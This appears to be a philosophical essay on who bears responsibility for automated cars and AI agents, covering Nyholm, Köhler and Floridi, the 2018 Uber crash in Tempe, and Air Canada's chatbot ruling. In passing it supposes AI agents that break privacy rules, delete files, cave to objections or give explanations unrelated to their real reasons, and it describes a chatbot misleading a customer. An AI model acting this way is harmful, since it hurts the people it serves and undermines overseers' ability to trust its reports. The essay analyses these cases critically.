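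An automated car has basic agency because it uses its sensors and an internal model of the road to reach a destination. It has principled agency because its designers program it to obey traffic rules. Its agency is supervised and deferential because either the person inside can take over or engineers monitor its performance and update it. But it can't discuss the reasons for and against what it did, or take responsibility as an adult can, so Nyholm denies that it has responsible agency.

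He gives a small child the same grades as the car, but the child can do far more kinds of things and, unlike the car, can act on its own initiative.

### Why the car does not act alone

Nyholm compares two ways a child can act under its parents' supervision. If the child plays with its toys because it wants to, it is acting on its own, even though a parent is watching. If the parent tells the child to rake leaves and checks that it does the job properly, the two are acting together. Nyholm calls this collaborative agency, and says it remains collaborative even if the child does most of the raking.

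Nyholm thinks the car is like the child with the rake. The passenger, not the car, decides to go to the grocery store, while designers and lawmakers decide how the car should treat safety and traffic rules. A military robot likewise serves goals that its commanders set. He cites a 2012 report by the Defense Science Board, an advisory body to the US military, which says that there are no fully autonomous machines, just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers.

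Nyholm counts a machine that serves someone else's ends as a collaborator rather than a lone agent, because he explicitly has a hierarchy in mind. Evans, Robbins and Bryson draw the opposite conclusion from the same fact because they reserve the word "collaboration" for partners of similar status.

Nyholm also denies that unpredictability is enough to excuse the humans. Someone who knowingly uses dangerous equipment that runs on a randomising algorithm is responsible for the harm it does, even though nobody could have predicted that harm. There would be a responsibility gap only if the machine were an independent agent in some strong sense. Nyholm accepts that perhaps no one would be responsible for what a military robot did if it magically appeared on a battlefield and joined the fighting, but engineers build real military robots and officers deploy them.

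### Finding the responsible human

To show how responsibility works in an unequal collaboration, Nyholm imagines an adult and a child robbing a bank. The robbery is the adult's idea. The child carries the gun and does most of the work, while the adult supervises and would step in with orders if necessary. We would hold the adult responsible, because the adult started and managed the robbery and is the only fully responsible moral agent of the two.

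This seems right about the robbery, but a car crash is different because the adult intends the wrong that the pair commit, whereas the man in the Tesla only wanted to get somewhere. The crash is closer to a case where a child, raking leaves as instructed, flicks a stone through a neighbour's window. The parent should probably pay for the window, but whether the parent is to blame depends on whether they could have foreseen the accident. So the robbery explains why responsibility can fall on someone other than the agent that does the work, but it doesn't show that the supervisor deserves blame for an accident.

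Nyholm applies the model to cases based on the two crashes. If a person supervises the driving and would take over when necessary, he thinks it makes sense to hold that person responsible, as Tesla did. If the manufacturer monitors the car and keeps updating it to drive as its engineers think it should, he holds the people who make and update it mainly responsible. He doesn't claim to have a general rule, and instead lists questions to ask about each case:

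- Who is supervising and controlling the car while it drives itself?
- Who can start it, take over from it or at least stop it?
- Whose preferences about driving style does it follow?
- Who is in the best position to observe how it behaves on the road?
- Who understands how it works, at least in outline?

He adds that ownership and people's roles matter too, since not every responsibility depends on direct control.

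These answers depend on how well people actually supervise the car. Engineers who update a car after a crash can prevent the next one, but they did not watch over this trip the way the parent watches the child rake. The man in the Tesla could watch, but may have found it hard to do well. Nyholm reports an argument by Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin that accidents with automated cars will be so rare that it would be unfair to expect users to stay attentive enough to prevent them. They would make all users share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance.

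Research on attention supports their worry. José Cañas (2022), in *AI and Ethics When Human Beings Collaborate With AI Agents*, cites interviews with 12 human factors experts, who almost unanimously named people's poor ability to monitor as the main problem with automation. He also describes an experiment by Mishler and Chen on alarms in automated cars. In one version, the alarm meant that the driver had to take the wheel. In the other, the car kept driving and tried to correct its own error while the driver judged whether it was doing the right thing. Drivers responded faster and more accurately when they had to take the wheel. Judging a machine's driving can therefore be harder than driving, which makes it less fair to assume that a supervisor could have prevented a crash.

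Nyholm restricts his account to machines that people can control, update or at least stop. He accepts that real responsibility gaps could appear if people lost control of more advanced robots, and says we should not design cars or weapons of that kind. The restriction is sensible, but it makes his reply depend on companies and armies building machines that people can actually supervise.

### Whether being supervised is acting together

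The philosopher Sebastian Köhler replied to Nyholm in 2020. He accepts that the car has supervised agency and agrees with Nyholm about which humans are responsible. But he denies that the car and its passenger act together, so he thinks Nyholm is wrong about why those humans are responsible.

Philosophers who study joint action generally agree that people who take a walk together share an intention, unlike strangers who happen to walk side by side, but they disagree about what sharing an intention involves. Margaret Gilbert holds that the participants make commitments that oblige each of them to do their part and entitle the others to expect it. Köhler points out that only moral agents can have such obligations, which would exclude the car. John Searle holds that each participant must have an intention of the form "we intend". He regards such intentions as a basic biological phenomenon, which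 would exclude every machine.

Michael Bratman's account is less demanding, and Köhler considers it Nyholm's best hope. Applied to two people searching a building, Bratman's conditions are roughly these:

1. Each of them intends that the two of them search the building.
2. Each intends that they do it because both of them have this intention, and by means of plans that mesh.
3. All of this is common knowledge between them.

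Their plans mesh if they can search in a way that violates neither plan. For example, one rescuer may plan to use the ladder and the other the stairs. But if each plans to take the only torch to a different floor, at least one plan will have to change before they can share an intention.

Köhler argues that a car can do its job without meeting even the first condition. The passenger intends to use the car to get home, and the car, if it intends anything, intends to reach a certain address. Neither has to intend that the two of them drive home. The car is still supervised, so supervision is not enough for acting together.

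Nyholm could reply that Bratman describes equals, while his own account concerns a superior and a subordinate. Köhler anticipates this reply. Scott Shapiro, a legal philosopher, extends Bratman's conditions to groups with a chain of command by requiring subordinates to adopt their superior's orders as part of their own plans. But the subordinates must still intend the joint activity, so the car has the same problem as before. Shapiro prefers a weaker condition, that participants only have to accept a shared plan. Köhler answers that the car doesn't have to accept one either.

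### Weaker accounts of joint action

Köhler's argument shows that a supervised machine need not be acting with anyone, but it doesn't rule out that some machine could. He leaves open whether a machine with the right internal organisation might one day have the intentions Bratman describes. Like Nyholm, he assumes that whether something has an intention depends on the role a state plays in producing its behaviour, not on what it is made of. By that standard, he is willing to say that a program playing the board game Go aims to win.

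The question is harder for today's AI agents than it was for cars. Suppose a programmer and an AI agent are preparing a software release. The agent keeps a list of the remaining tasks, drops a task when the programmer does it herself, and asks her what to do when two parts of the plan conflict. If a Go program can aim to win, it is not obvious why this agent couldn't intend that the two of them finish the release. It also adjusts its plans to fit hers. One could still say that it only intends to complete the tasks on its list, and that the programmer is using it as a tool to do so. Its behaviour fits both descriptions. We would learn more by seeing whether it helps with parts of the release that nobody assigned to it.

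Human collaboration also gives us reason to want weaker conditions than Bratman's. The four-year-old who bakes a cake with a parent may not form intentions about the parent's intentions. An account that fits the child might require only that both pursue the same result and adjust to each other. Some AI agents would meet this condition, and perhaps some cars would too. But a weaker account also implies less about collaborators. Calling a machine a collaborator because it adjusts to people while pursuing a result they want doesn't settle whether anyone may reproach it.

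Cañas argues that when two people collaborate, each supervises the other, and that otherwise neither shares responsibility for what the other does. Nyholm's car would not meet this requirement, because in his account only the human supervises. A car that checks whether its driver is awake would come closer, but it would be strange to conclude that it shares responsibility for the driver's mistakes when it can only sound an alarm that someone else designed. Cañas can call such a car accountable only because he uses the word mainly to mean being able to explain one's behaviour, which leaves out the judgement and consequences in Bovens's definition.

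### Responsibility for using an instrument

Köhler's own, simpler explanation is that the passenger and the manufacturer are responsible because they use the car as an instrument, or supply it for others to use as one. An instrument in his sense can be an agent, as when people use horses for transport, cats to control mice and dogs to find drugs. We already have standards for using animals in these ways.

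Whoever trains and sells a police dog must make sure it can do the job and that its handler can control it. The seller must also reduce the risk that it will hurt someone and warn buyers of the remaining risk. The handler must not set the dog on innocent people or use it where the danger to bystanders is too great. Köhler thinks similar standards apply to AI, but that they should be stricter because designers have more control over a machine than trainers have over a dog.

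Köhler also uses this to answer the worry about unpredictability. Nobody can predict the moves of a strong chess program, but it can't hurt anyone. Sending out an armed robot without being able to predict whether or how it will do its job is reckless, so whoever sends it is responsible. A well-tested car lies between these cases, because its makers can predict that it will usually drive safely but can't rule out a crash. Köhler says that if the risk was low and everyone took proper care, we should call a crash an accident for which nobody is responsible, as we do with other instruments. He doesn't regard that as a responsibility gap, because nobody ought to have been responsible.

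Köhler has the better explanation. As he points out, Nyholm's questions are the ones an investigator would ask about any dangerous instrument. They identify the responsible human just as well if we delete the word "collaboration" from Nyholm's paper. Köhler even says that the adult in the bank robbery is responsible because he or she uses the child as an instrument. This fits the robbery well, although it sounds harsh when applied to a parent and child raking leaves.

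But Köhler's account doesn't settle whether a machine can be a teammate. His examples include police dogs, which officers use and also often regard as partners, and he doesn't argue that being used by others rules out belonging to a team. Köhler would give the humans much the same duties as Wood gives handlers, yet Wood wants handlers to see the system as a teammate.

### Humans who are not on the same team

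Nyholm admits that his approach has most trouble when several humans are involved and are not working together. The test car that hit the bus was an easy case because the person inside belonged to the organisation that built and updated it. A private owner does not belong to the company that keeps updating her car's software. When she sends the car to the grocery store, she sets the goal, but the company largely determines how the car pursues it. The car is then collaborating with both of them, and Nyholm leaves open who is responsible for what.

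Roos de Jong, in a 2020 reply, argues that this brings the responsibility gap back. She agrees with Nyholm that automated cars do not act independently of people. But his questions may each have a different answer. One person may be able to stop the car, while a second updates it, a third is best placed to observe it, and the car follows the preferences of a fourth. The owner and the company have separate goals and perhaps conflicting interests, and neither commands the other. Nyholm's model of supervisors and subordinates does not explain how to divide responsibility between them.

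The same would happen with the rescue robot. The team leader could have called it back, but only the manufacturer can update it. Each has part of the control that Nyholm looks for, so each could point to what the other should have done.

De Jong considers assigning all responsibility to one party in advance. She notes that Volvo, Google and Mercedes had already said they would accept full responsibility for collisions their autonomous cars cause. But she draws on Danaher to argue that people may find it unfair to blame a company's managers severely for a crash the managers could hardly have anticipated, even if everyone knew the rule beforehand. If we instead blame each person for a small part, she doubts that the total blame will match the harm.

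This last worry seems less serious than the others, because blame is not a fixed amount to be divided. If two guards each leave a gate open because they assume the other will close it, we can blame both fully. The more serious worries are that everyone in the chain may have acted reasonably given what they knew, or that nobody can find out afterwards who did what. De Jong's objection therefore doesn't refute most of Nyholm's argument. Nyholm shows that there are humans to question, although, as De Jong shows, finding them doesn't tell us how much blame any of them deserves.

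### Whether a robot can be a good colleague

In the later paper *Can a Robot Be a Good Colleague?*, Nyholm and Smids (2020) start from the fact that some people already treat robots as colleagues, such as soldiers who have given destroyed robots military funerals and medals. They argue that a robot's behaviour can meet many of the criteria for being a good colleague. It would be harder for a robot to be a good friend or romantic partner, because we care more about the inner lives of friends and lovers than about those of colleagues.

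Pär Segerdahl summarises their criteria on The Ethics Blog (2020). A good colleague works well with others towards goals, is reliable, treats people with respect, gives support when they need it, makes pleasant conversation, learns with the others and shares their work-related values. His summary does not include answering for mistakes, although he says the list was never meant to be complete. Most people would want to add that requirement, because someone who was cheerful and punctual but refused to discuss an error that had set the others back a week would not be a good colleague.

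Segerdahl accepts that employers often want only the right behaviour. He describes a grocery store manager who advertised for staff who "like people" and put the phrase in quotation marks. But he worries about what will happen if such outward behaviour becomes so common that we forget it differs from actually liking people.

Bieber and Unruh (2025), in *The Potential and Limitations of Artificial Colleagues*, argue that inner life matters at work too. Colleagues offer each other solidarity, which sometimes means giving something up to help, and recognition, which means more from someone who knows how hard the job is. An AI system has no projects of its own to set aside and has never struggled with the job, so they think it can offer only limited solidarity and recognition. It also can't decide to resign. They think it does best at shared achievement, since people may accomplish things with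 it that they couldn't alone.

Nyholm has since moved towards Bieber and Unruh's position. They report that by 2024 he treated being a good colleague as a matter of degree and allowed that robots might be good colleagues only to a limited degree. They also say that their argument does not rule out AI systems being great team members. The disagreement is therefore mainly about what makes work relationships valuable, and both sides allow that a machine could be a team member without being a full colleague.

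Nyholm's car is at most a member of this limited kind. He calls it a collaborator but places it under people who can stop, overrule and reprogram it, and he holds those people responsible for what it does. He therefore concedes the critic's point that the machine is not a peer. But if his account of collaboration is right, it counts against the claim that everyone who takes part in shared work must be accountable, because neither the car nor the child with the rake is a responsible agent. The critic can still say that a teammate must be more than a collaborator, but has to argue for this without simply repeating that teammates are accountable.

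### AI agents that defend and change what they do

Nyholm denied that automated cars are responsible agents partly because they can't discuss their reasons. An AI agent built on a language model can at least appear to discuss its reasons. Suppose a programmer asks one to make a website faster, and it does so by storing customers' addresses where every employee can read them. A reviewer objects that this breaks the project's privacy rule. The agent agrees, explains which part of the rule it broke, and finds another way to speed up the site. On another occasion, the reviewer wrongly objects to a change, and the agent points to an exception in the rule and keeps the change.

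The agent appears to meet Nyholm's definition. It pursues a goal within rules, responds to criticism, and defends or changes its conduct by appealing to a principle. It might be very bad at defending a decision about whom to rescue first, but that doesn't matter because the definition covers responsible agency within a limited domain. Nyholm defines agency by what an agent can do, so he can't easily dismiss this one merely because it is a machine.

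But the agent may only be producing the kind of text that usually follows criticism. Language models often give in to objections, sound or not, and an agent that always gives in is showing deference rather than responsibility. A team could test this by mixing sound objections with mistaken ones and seeing whether the agent can tell them apart. The agent's explanation might also have little to do with why it made the change. If it says it kept a slow step because of the privacy rule, a tester can remove the rule, run the task again and see whether the step disappears. The team could also check whether the agent avoids the same violation next week. A person who has understood a criticism usually remembers it, but many agents start each task with no record of the previous one unless someone provides it.

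People fail such tests too. They give in to a confident boss, invent reasons afterwards and repeat their mistakes. So an occasional failure doesn't show that an agent is only imitating responsible conduct. But it would be hard to credit an agent with understanding criticism if it regularly failed all three tests.

Bieber and Unruh would probably say that even an agent that passed was simulating. They argue that someone who only simulates care for us is not our friend, and that we would be right to be upset if we found out. Their argument is convincing about care but less so about giving reasons. If the agent cites an exception in the privacy rule and the exception exists, the reviewer has a good reason to accept the change, whatever goes on inside the agent. The value of an apology, however, depends on whether the speaker regrets anything. An agent might therefore really provide much of what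 a team wants from answerability while only imitating remorse.

If an AI agent became a responsible agent in Nyholm's sense, his own reply would face a difficulty. The adult in the bank robbery is solely responsible because the child is not yet a responsible agent. If the child were 25, the two would share the responsibility. Similarly, the AI agent's supervisors could no longer be sure of bearing all the responsibility for what it does, and some would fall on an agent that, as DeBardeleben argues, has nothing at stake.

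Even if the agent had the abilities in Nyholm's definition, it would also still lack the equal footing that Nyholm associates with responsible agency, because nobody around it would owe it a justification. The reviewer can delete the agent's change without answering its defence, however good, and the company can retrain the agent to stop making such arguments. A human programmer whose manager overrules her can at least complain to someone else or leave.

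## The fatal Uber test-car crash of 2018 and responsibility spread over many people

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself, and Rafaela Vasquez, Uber's safety operator, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Engineers, managers and officials had all made decisions that contributed to the death, but the criminal courts punished only Vasquez. The case therefore tests the claim that the people and organisations around a machine can answer for what it does.

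### What the software detected

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car, a modified Volvo SUV, was traveling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then relied mainly on lidar, which measures distance with laser light, to classify her and predict her path.

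| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
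| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it ignored her earlier positions, which showed that she was walking across the road. Its designers also hadn't programmed it to consider that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk. Yet Uber used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its safety operators to expect jaywalkers.

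With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber's engineers had designed it to delay braking for one second in such an emergency because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. Uber had designed the car to brake after the delay as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the crash, not just to make the impact less severe. Braking could no longer prevent the crash, so with 0.2 seconds left the car sounded an alert and started a plan to slow down gradually.

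The Volvo had its own collision warning and emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its standard system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse. But a British test on a closed course also found that a standard Volvo either missed a dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

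### The operator and her employer

Uber required operators to watch the road with their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and prohibited them from using phones. Vasquez's phone account streamed a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone, once for 26.5 seconds. She looked down again 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about 1 second before it. She began to steer away 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

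Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the tablet operators used to report events to Uber, but the tablet's data showed no such activity. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

Until autumn 2017, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and the other to record events on a laptop. It then introduced the tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. The change removed a second person who might have seen Herzberg or told Vasquez to put her phone away, and it meant the remaining operator sometimes had to look away from the road to do her job.

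A camera in each car faced the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule, fired nine and retrained the others. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode and had received a performance reward a few months earlier.

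The NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully when it seldom fails. She still chose to stream a show, but Uber should have expected some operators to make that choice, especially after catching 18 of them. Bruce Landsberg, the agency's vice chairman, added in a separate statement that Uber's managers had become complacent too. Because the tests were going well, they decided they no longer needed the second person.

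### One death, two judgements

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a failure to deal with their complacency, all of which it traced to an "inadequate safety culture". It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors.

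Vasquez comes first in this account, as she does in the criminal case. But none of the agency's six recommendations is about how she or any other individual should behave. Two went to Arizona, one to Uber, one to an association of state motor vehicle officials and two to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety. The agency wanted to prevent another crash, so it addressed the organisations that could change how companies test cars. By law it doesn't assign fault or blame, and nobody may use its report as evidence in a civil suit for damages.

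After reviewing the case, the Yavapai County Attorney's office announced in March 2019 that it had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, a felony that carries at least a year in prison, according to ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. She had told investigators that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", as FOX 29's *Driver in deadly Tempe Uber crash pleads guilty to endangerment* reports.

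In July 2023, more than five years after the crash, Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). Under the plea agreement, the offence would become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

Uber did face some consequences. Arizona's governor suspended its tests eight days after the crash, and Uber closed its Tempe operation that May. Reuters reported in March 2018 that the company had settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter, so no jury had to divide the fault between Uber and anyone else in their case. But a settlement can compensate a family without giving the public an explanation. The closure probably hurt many people who had done nothing wrong, since the Tempe centre had employed 254 operators.

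Vasquez can be guilty of endangering Herzberg even if Uber made the crash much more likely. But someone who knew only the outcome of the criminal case would think that one distracted woman had caused the death, and would not know that Uber's engineers had made the car wait a second before braking.

### Whether she was a moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares people who operate automated systems to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. When a system fails, a person who had little control over it can take the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology. Elish posted a version of the paper in 2016, two years before the crash, so she did not invent the term to describe Vasquez.

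One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators thought the reactor contained too much water, so they shut off pumps that were cooling it. The control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, and they had to infer it from another tank, which misleadingly remained full. Newspapers still blamed human error.

Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose until the plane stalled. The plane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. News reports focused on the pilots' failure to understand the situation, though Airbus knew that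 the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them on other planes.

Elish doesn't think operators always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The technicians couldn't tell anything was wrong unless patients complained of pain. The public didn't hear about the overdoses until nearly two years after the first one, and by then investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form mainly after highly publicised accidents, before anyone has established the causes.

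The early response in Tempe fits this pattern. Television stations and websites repeatedly showed a video of Vasquez looking down just before the impact. Within days, the city's police chief said it appeared that Uber "would likely not be at fault" but didn't rule out charges against her. Uber had given her a job that people do badly, which was to watch a system that usually worked and take over within seconds when it didn't.

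Vasquez had more control over the outcome than the pilots of Flight 447, who were struggling with confusing information. She had a clear view of the road and could have taken control at any time by braking or steering. She missed the danger because she was looking away from the road, toward where she had put her phone before the trip began. Elish, writing before the final NTSB report, treated it as uncertain whether Vasquez had been looking at her phone or at the car's tablet. The evidence that it was her phone makes the case a weaker example of blaming someone for what she couldn't control.

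The technology's reputation also suffered, since the NTSB described its defects in detail. The metaphor fits the punishment much better than the investigation. Vasquez deserved some blame, but she was the only person a criminal court held responsible for a danger that many people had helped to create. That is unfair to her, even if her sentence was lenient. It is also unfair to Herzberg's family, who had reason to want answers from the people who decided how the car would brake.

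### Holding every contributor responsible

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to look for one culprit in cases like this. In *Faultless Responsibility* (2016), Luciano Floridi, who had earlier argued, with Sanders, that machines can be accountable without being morally responsible, considers harms that result from many actions, none of which need be wrong in itself. He proposes holding everyone who causally contributed to such a harm fully responsible by default, whether or not they intended it or were at fault.

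The scheme combines ideas from three fields. It takes strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault, from law. Backpropagation trains neural networks by passing the error in the output back through the network to work out how to adjust each connection. Floridi similarly wants responsibility for a bad outcome to pass back to everyone who contributed, so that they all change what they do. He also relies on common knowledge, which here means that everyone knows the rule in advance and knows that the others know it. People then have a reason to check on each other before anything goes wrong.

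Applied to the crash, the scheme works roughly like this:

1. Identify the harm, which is Herzberg's death.
2. Find everyone whose actions contributed to it. They include Vasquez, the engineers who designed the one-second delay, the managers who removed the second operator, the supervisors who didn't check the recordings, and the officials who let Uber test without first reviewing its safety plans. Floridi also allows artificial agents into the network, so the driving software counts.
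3. Hold each of them fully responsible by default. Uber's managers can't reduce their share by pointing to Vasquez, and she can't reduce hers by pointing to them.
4. Let evidence override the default. For example, a mechanic who had serviced the car could cite the NTSB's finding that no mechanical fault contributed.
5. Get the contributors to change what they do, see whether the outcome improves, and repeat the process if it doesn't.

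After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept tracking an object's movements when its classification changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also removed the one-second delay before braking, left Volvo's automatic braking system on and put a second person back in each car. A new camera system sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, a car with the new software began braking more than 4 seconds before the original time of impact and avoided Herzberg.

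The city of Tempe made a change that shows why Floridi doesn't require fault. The road's median had a decorative X of red bricks that looked like a path, although signs prohibited crossing there. Nobody knows whether Herzberg used it, and whoever designed it probably saw nothing dangerous about it. The city replaced the bricks with rocks that are hard to walk on, without anyone having to decide who was to blame.

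The crash also shows that Floridi must mean something weaker than "to blame" when he calls people "responsible". Herzberg helped cause her own death by crossing where she did, so the scheme makes her fully responsible by default, along with Uber. It would be callous to say that she was as much to blame as Uber, and more reasonable to say that a safer crossing, or a different decision by her, would also have prevented the crash. But then we can use the scheme to find where changes might help, and we still have to judge separately who did wrong. Several people fairly clearly did wrong at Tempe, so the crash isn't a pure case of the kind Floridi has in mind.

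### Extended agency and the comparison with corporations

The anthropologist F. Allan Hanson makes the more radical proposal in *Beyond the Skin Bag* (2009) that the agent behind an action often includes the tools and machines involved as well as the human. On this theory of extended agency, responsibility belongs to the whole combination of people and technology. The agent that killed Herzberg would be the combination of Vasquez, the software, the car and the company that put them together.

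Hanson's view describes the crash better than saying that either Vasquez or the software did it. The engineers relied on Vasquez to handle emergencies, and she relied on the car to handle nearly everything, so neither she nor the car was doing the whole job of driving. Hanson's view also includes the machine in the responsible group without requiring it to be responsible by itself, which would suit people who want to call machines teammates.

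Even if Hanson is right that the combination of a woman, a company and a car acted, nobody can question a combination. Someone has to speak for it, so a family that wants an explanation still needs to know which people to ask. A court can fine or imprison only certain parts of the combination, which ceased to exist when Uber closed its Tempe operation.

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Christian List, a philosopher at LMU Munich, compares AI systems with corporations, a more stable kind of group. Both are non-human agents that pursue goals and affect the world. List thinks either can be morally responsible if it can judge right and wrong and act on those judgements, has the information it needs to do so, and controls what it does. A well-organised corporation can meet these conditions, for example by having a department that can stop an unsafe project.

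Uber could have supervised its operators more closely, since it had cameras that could show whether they were paying attention and the power to put a second person in the car. After the crash, it accepted criticism and reorganised itself, as we expect a responsible agent to do. The driving software did nothing like this. It could represent an object in its path but not a reason why hitting a person would be wrong, and Uber's engineers made the corrections. Comparing machines with companies therefore gives a good reason to hold Uber responsible as a company, but no reason to hold this car responsible.

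List tentatively accepts that a future AI system could meet the conditions. Until one does, he would let autonomous systems operate in high-stakes settings only if someone else is made liable for what they do. This resembles Champagne and Tonkens's proposal that an officer accept responsibility for a weapon in advance, except that a company can take on the liability. A company has more money than an officer and can change how it operates. If Arizona had required Uber to accept such liability before testing, there would have been less doubt about who had to pay, though Uber could still have left Vasquez to face the criminal charge.

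### Whether anyone enforces it

If everyone is responsible, nobody may have to act. This is another form of the problem of many hands, since each contributor can admit to a share of the responsibility and wait for somebody else to pay or apologise. The outcome in Tempe was arguably worse, because the investigation spread responsibility over a company, a state and several individuals, but only the employee with the least power to change the system was held criminally responsible.

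Floridi can reply that his aim is to change behaviour, not to find the guilty. By this standard, the response to the crash partly succeeded, because Uber's tests became safer. The reply is also good when nobody has done wrong, as with the bricks. But his approach doesn't help a family who want someone to admit fault. It may also be poor at deterring carelessness, because a manager who learns that she will be fully responsible whether or not she was careful has less reason to be careful, unless care also affects what happens to her afterwards.

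Changing behaviour also requires someone with the power to insist on it. As of November 2019, Arizona, where the crash happened, had introduced no new requirements for tests with an operator in the car, so another company could have run its tests there just as Uber had. Pennsylvania published guidance, and officials told the NTSB that the crash had strongly influenced it.

### What sharing responsibility requires

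Dividing responsibility among several people depends on having records of what each of them did. Investigators could check Vasquez's account of what she was doing against the car's data, the video, the tablet's log and records from the streaming services. They knew much less about her supervisors. Uber said that managers randomly checked the recordings, but it kept a record only when they found a violation, so it couldn't show how often they had looked. When there are better records of operators than of managers, it is easier to blame the operators, regardless of who is more at fault.

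Responsibility also depends on duties that people define beforehand. Vasquez's duties were clear. She had to watch the road, stay off her phone and take over in an emergency. Uber had no safety plan that assigned responsibility for assessing risks, and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also did that job, without experience in safety management. An investigator could therefore identify the exact duty Vasquez had broken, but it was much harder to say who should have asked whether the one-second delay was safe with only one person in the car. Uber later created a separate safety department, which became responsible for that question.

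Finally, accountability requires an institution that can judge everyone involved. In the United States, NHTSA traditionally regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers, but a test car that shares control with its operator doesn't fit this division. The NTSB could examine all the parties but could not punish any of them. Federal law requires the Department of Transportation to reply to the NTSB's recommendations within 90 days, and NHTSA (2020) replied in March 2020. The department is therefore answerable but faces little sanction, because it may refuse a recommendation as long as it gives its reasons.

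A team that works with an AI agent will seldom have an independent investigator. If the agent deletes a customer's files, the person who looks into it may be the manager who decided that nobody needed to check its work. The manager can easily establish that an employee clicked "approve", but may not think to ask why one employee had to approve so many actions.

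## Air Canada's chatbot and the defence that the machine is responsible

In February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in Canada ruled on a mistake made by Air Canada's chatbot. The mistake was much smaller than those Uber's software made in the Elaine Herzberg case, where no civil court had to decide what the company owed her family.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. Its answer linked to a page on the same website that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid full fare both ways and applied for a refund within a week. Months later, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading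 words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. Moffatt and the airline couldn't agree on a refund.

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly gave misleading information, and that relying on this information was reasonable and caused a loss. Air Canada argued that the correct rule was on another page. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, replied that customers have no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another isn't.

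He awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, the difference between what he thought Moffatt had paid and what the reduced fares would have cost. Interest of $36.14 and tribunal fees of $125 brought the total to $812.02. The ticket prices and taxes listed in the decision give a difference of $670.88, so Moffatt seems to have received $20 too little.

### Whether the airline blamed its chatbot

According to Rivers, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, and didn't explain why. He wrote that the airline was "in effect" suggesting that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the website, so the airline was responsible for its answers as it was for any other page. Many accounts of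 the case attribute Rivers's "separate legal entity" wording to the airline. California's Senate Judiciary Committee, in *AB 316* (2025), repeats a news report that does so.

Air Canada's argument would have been weak even if a clerk had told Moffatt about the 90 days, because employers are generally liable for what employees do in the course of their work. Moffatt therefore didn't need the tribunal to decide whether the chatbot was more like a web page or a clerk. The difference would have mattered more inside the airline, which could have asked a clerk where she got the idea and disciplined her if she had made it up.

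### What a small-claims decision leaves open

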